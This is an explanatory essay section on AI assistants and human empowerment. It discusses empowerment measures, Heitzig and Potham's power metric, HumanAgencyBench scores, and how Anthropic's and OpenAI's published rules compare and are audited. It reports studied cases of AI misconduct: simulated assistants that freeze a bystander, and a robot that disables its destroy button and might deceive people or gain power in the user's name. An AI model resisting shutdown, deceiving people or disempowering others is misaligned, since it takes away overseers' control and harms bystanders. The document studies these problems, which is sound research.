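### Predictable choices can still matter

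Empower has the assistant use predictability to decide which choices belong to the programmer. But a variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference, and a choice that matters a great deal can be easy to predict. The agent at Greenfields, for example, nearly always made the same choices when left to itself. A model with such strong habits would probably find "yield per hectare" predictable and write it without stopping, although the board's decision could depend on that phrase.

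Lowering the tolerance for unpredictable text would make the assistant stop more often, but people may not want that. In the study with 18 people, the assistant could continue until the combined probability fell to about 6%, which is an average of 87% per token over 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. A programmer who wants fewer interruptions will therefore tend to let the assistant make more of the decisions.

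### Empowering one person at another's expense

Ruth's assistant could keep her options open by booking every free viewing in the new city, which would leave other tenants with none. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in small simulated grids. In each grid, a user and a bystander walk towards goals that keep moving, while an assistant that serves only the user rearranges the boxes in their way. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

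The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
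| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment maximiser already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone. Whether a more capable assistant did more or less damage therefore depended on its objective.

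The disempowerment rates depend partly on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the assistant leaves it there because the user never needs to go that way. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so doing nothing counts as disempowerment. Most people would judge leaving the box there less harshly than freezing someone.

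The joint objective, which counts both people's empowerment equally, raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the empowerment maximiser had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference to the bystander's empowerment in the others. The user reached fewer goals under the joint objective. Whether Ruth's assistant should accept a similar loss for strangers is an ethical question that can't be settled by measuring empowerment.

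### Measures of power that disagree

Mutual information doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. Suppose Ruth can choose between two flats. Now suppose she can only choose between two lotteries, each of which gives her one of two flats on a coin toss, with no flat in both. Her choice makes one bit of difference either way, because you can always tell from the flat she gets which option she chose. But with the lotteries, she can't be sure of getting any particular flat.

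Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals. Leaving out their discount for delay, it is

power = log₂ (sum of C² over all the goals she might have),

where C is the probability that she would achieve a goal if she had it. Squaring gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. The choice between two flats is worth log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, and the choice between two lotteries is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

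The two measures also disagree about how many flats an assistant should show her. Suppose Ruth is Boltzmann-rational, like the user who read the manual or the summary, with β = 3. The flat she wants is worth 1 to her and the others nothing:

| Flats on the list | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Mutual information, if she made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
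| 3 | 91% | 1.31 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised mutual information would keep adding flats to Ruth's list. One that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about 19, which avoids overwhelming her but still leaves her with the wrong flat almost half the time. If it cubed the probabilities instead of squaring them, it would stop at 9 or 10. Heitzig and Potham give formal reasons for squaring, but Ruth might reasonably prefer a list of three.

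The later paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that their measure can also favour asking for confirmation. With a 10% chance of error at each step and a small discount for delay, the robot's best policy is to ask once, which raises the value of her command from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means she gets what she wants immediately. Asking again would lower it slightly. The calculation assumes that her error rate stays the same however often the robot asks, whereas Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests went on.

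For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores so that those with the least power count most:

total = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people).

With ξ = 1, if Ruth and another tenant each have one bit of power, no gain for Ruth can make up for taking away the other tenant's last choice, but large gains for two people can. To protect one person's last choice against gains for 100 million users, ξ would have to be about 27. A developer who picks ξ is therefore deciding how many people must gain to outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

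### When the robot protects itself for the user's sake

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the robot no reward for its own power. In a small gridworld test, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way, without guessing where she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. It usually lets the person pause it, but for most settings it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gives her.

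This is a problem for separabilists who hope that valuing the user's power will remove the reasons for power-seeking. The more an assistant empowers Ruth, the more she loses if it disappears, so the objective favours its survival. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for example through research that only it can understand, and that it might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. The two aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when people's total power rises by the robot's own measure. But people whom the robot had deceived, or who could no longer switch it off, might consider that measure incomplete.

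As a partial remedy, they suggest making the robot plan as if it might at some point start acting at random or against people. It would then have a reason to teach Ruth to manage without it and perhaps to leave the destroy button working.

### Scoring assistants on six behaviours

Nobody can calculate Ruth's power over all her possible goals, so Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test assistants for behaviours that should support it. They had a language model write 500 user messages for each of six behaviours. A second model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies of 25 assistants by deducting points for listed faults. The averages were low to moderate:

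| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | An unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
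| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal for a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that lacks essential information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. On deferring important decisions, they averaged 59.5%, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Scores didn't rise steadily from one generation to the next. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

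The test for value manipulation is the hardest to interpret. If a user wants to choose between options by whether a name is a palindrome, an assistant can lose points for steering her towards the better-paid one. But telling her how much money she would lose could be ordinary rational persuasion. To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. o3 agreed moderately well with their average rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people agreed less well with the average of the others (0.32), and this low figure suggests that they don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency means.

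Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, because some users will prefer an assistant with lower scores. An experienced user, for example, may know that her question is vague and want a best guess straight away. The tests also consist of single messages, so they can't detect reliance that builds up over months.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

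Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's *Model Spec* both deal with the user's own power, though they organise it differently:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest | The company intends to optimise for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users |
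| Manipulation | Honesty is part of the second-highest priority, ethics | Models should not steer users with an agenda, and should depart from objectivity only on explicit instruction |
| User autonomy | Claude should respect the user's right to decide matters within her own life | Models should empower users to make their own decisions |
| Access and influence | Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight | Agents should keep their actions in proportion to the task and prefer reversible ones |

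The two companies also settle conflicts differently. Anthropic lists four properties in order of priority: being broadly safe, being broadly ethical, following the company's guidelines and being genuinely helpful. Being broadly safe means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic puts this above ethics because a model may have flawed values without detecting them. If Claude acquired access to avoid correction, it would violate the highest priority, however useful the access was to Ruth.

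Anthropic's first priority, human control over AI, doesn't directly protect Ruth's control over her job and her flat. Anthropic deals with that largely under the last of its four priorities, helpfulness, which it describes as treating users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

OpenAI ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), nobody outside the company can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm, the law and the order of authority itself. Other rules are defaults. For example, the assistant should argue for one side if a user tells it to, but it shouldn't depart from objectivity on its own.

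Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change some defaults, including an assistant's point of view. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover a rental company that builds an assistant on the same model. If Ruth finds her flat through such an assistant, she is also relying on the rental company's good conduct.

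The companies also differ on whether a model should pursue good outcomes by itself. OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model that follows instructions within limits has less reason to gather power for the future than one that sets out to improve the world. Anthropic wants Claude to act on good values and its own judgment, but to prioritize oversight in case those values turn out to be wrong.

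### Whether the rules limit helpfulness or define it

If helping means doing what the user asked, a rule about important decisions limits how much the assistant can help. When Ruth writes "just tell me whether to take the job" and the assistant declines, it has helped her less. But following the rule is part of helping her if the goal is to leave her better off and that includes having control over her own affairs.

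The difference matters when a loss of control brings a larger benefit. Suppose signing a lease without asking Ruth would save her money worth 10 points, and she would count the lost decision as 3 points. An assistant with her control built into its aim would sign, for a net gain of 7 points. An assistant that treats her control as a limit would ask her first, however large the saving. Mitelut and colleagues want agency to be separate and primary for this kind of reason, since a large enough benefit can always outweigh something that is only one part of a total.

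A limit that Ruth can't waive would go too far in her own affairs, because she may want the assistant to sign. A default that she can waive for a stated purpose and restore later protects her without preventing delegation. A fixed limit makes more sense for human oversight of the system, since a model that has gone wrong could affect millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

Another reason to write such choices down, according to OpenAI, is that "helpful" involves value judgments on which people disagree, so a more intelligent model won't discover its correct meaning. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make those judgments itself, and nobody could debate them in advance.

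### How well models follow the rules

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as described. Anthropic asks readers to remember the gap between intention and reality. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the rules, conflict with them, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

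*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using language models to write test cases from the developers' published rules and to judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. A reasonable average can therefore hide weakness on the rules that protect a user's judgment. These models are old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its constitution.

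*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite. The company reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but says a small part of the difference arises because it tests the older models against rules written after their release.

These tests work best for rules that a single reply can break, like the rule against steering. A rule about unhealthy reliance is harder to test, as Oberman's model showed. Rules about access need tests of what agents do, not just what they write, because an agent that takes far more access than it needs might still explain least privilege correctly.

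In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers who publish such rules should also report how they get their models to follow them and how well this works. For Ruth, the most useful report would give a separate figure for each rule instead of one average, include tests that run for months, and count how often agents take more access than their task needs.
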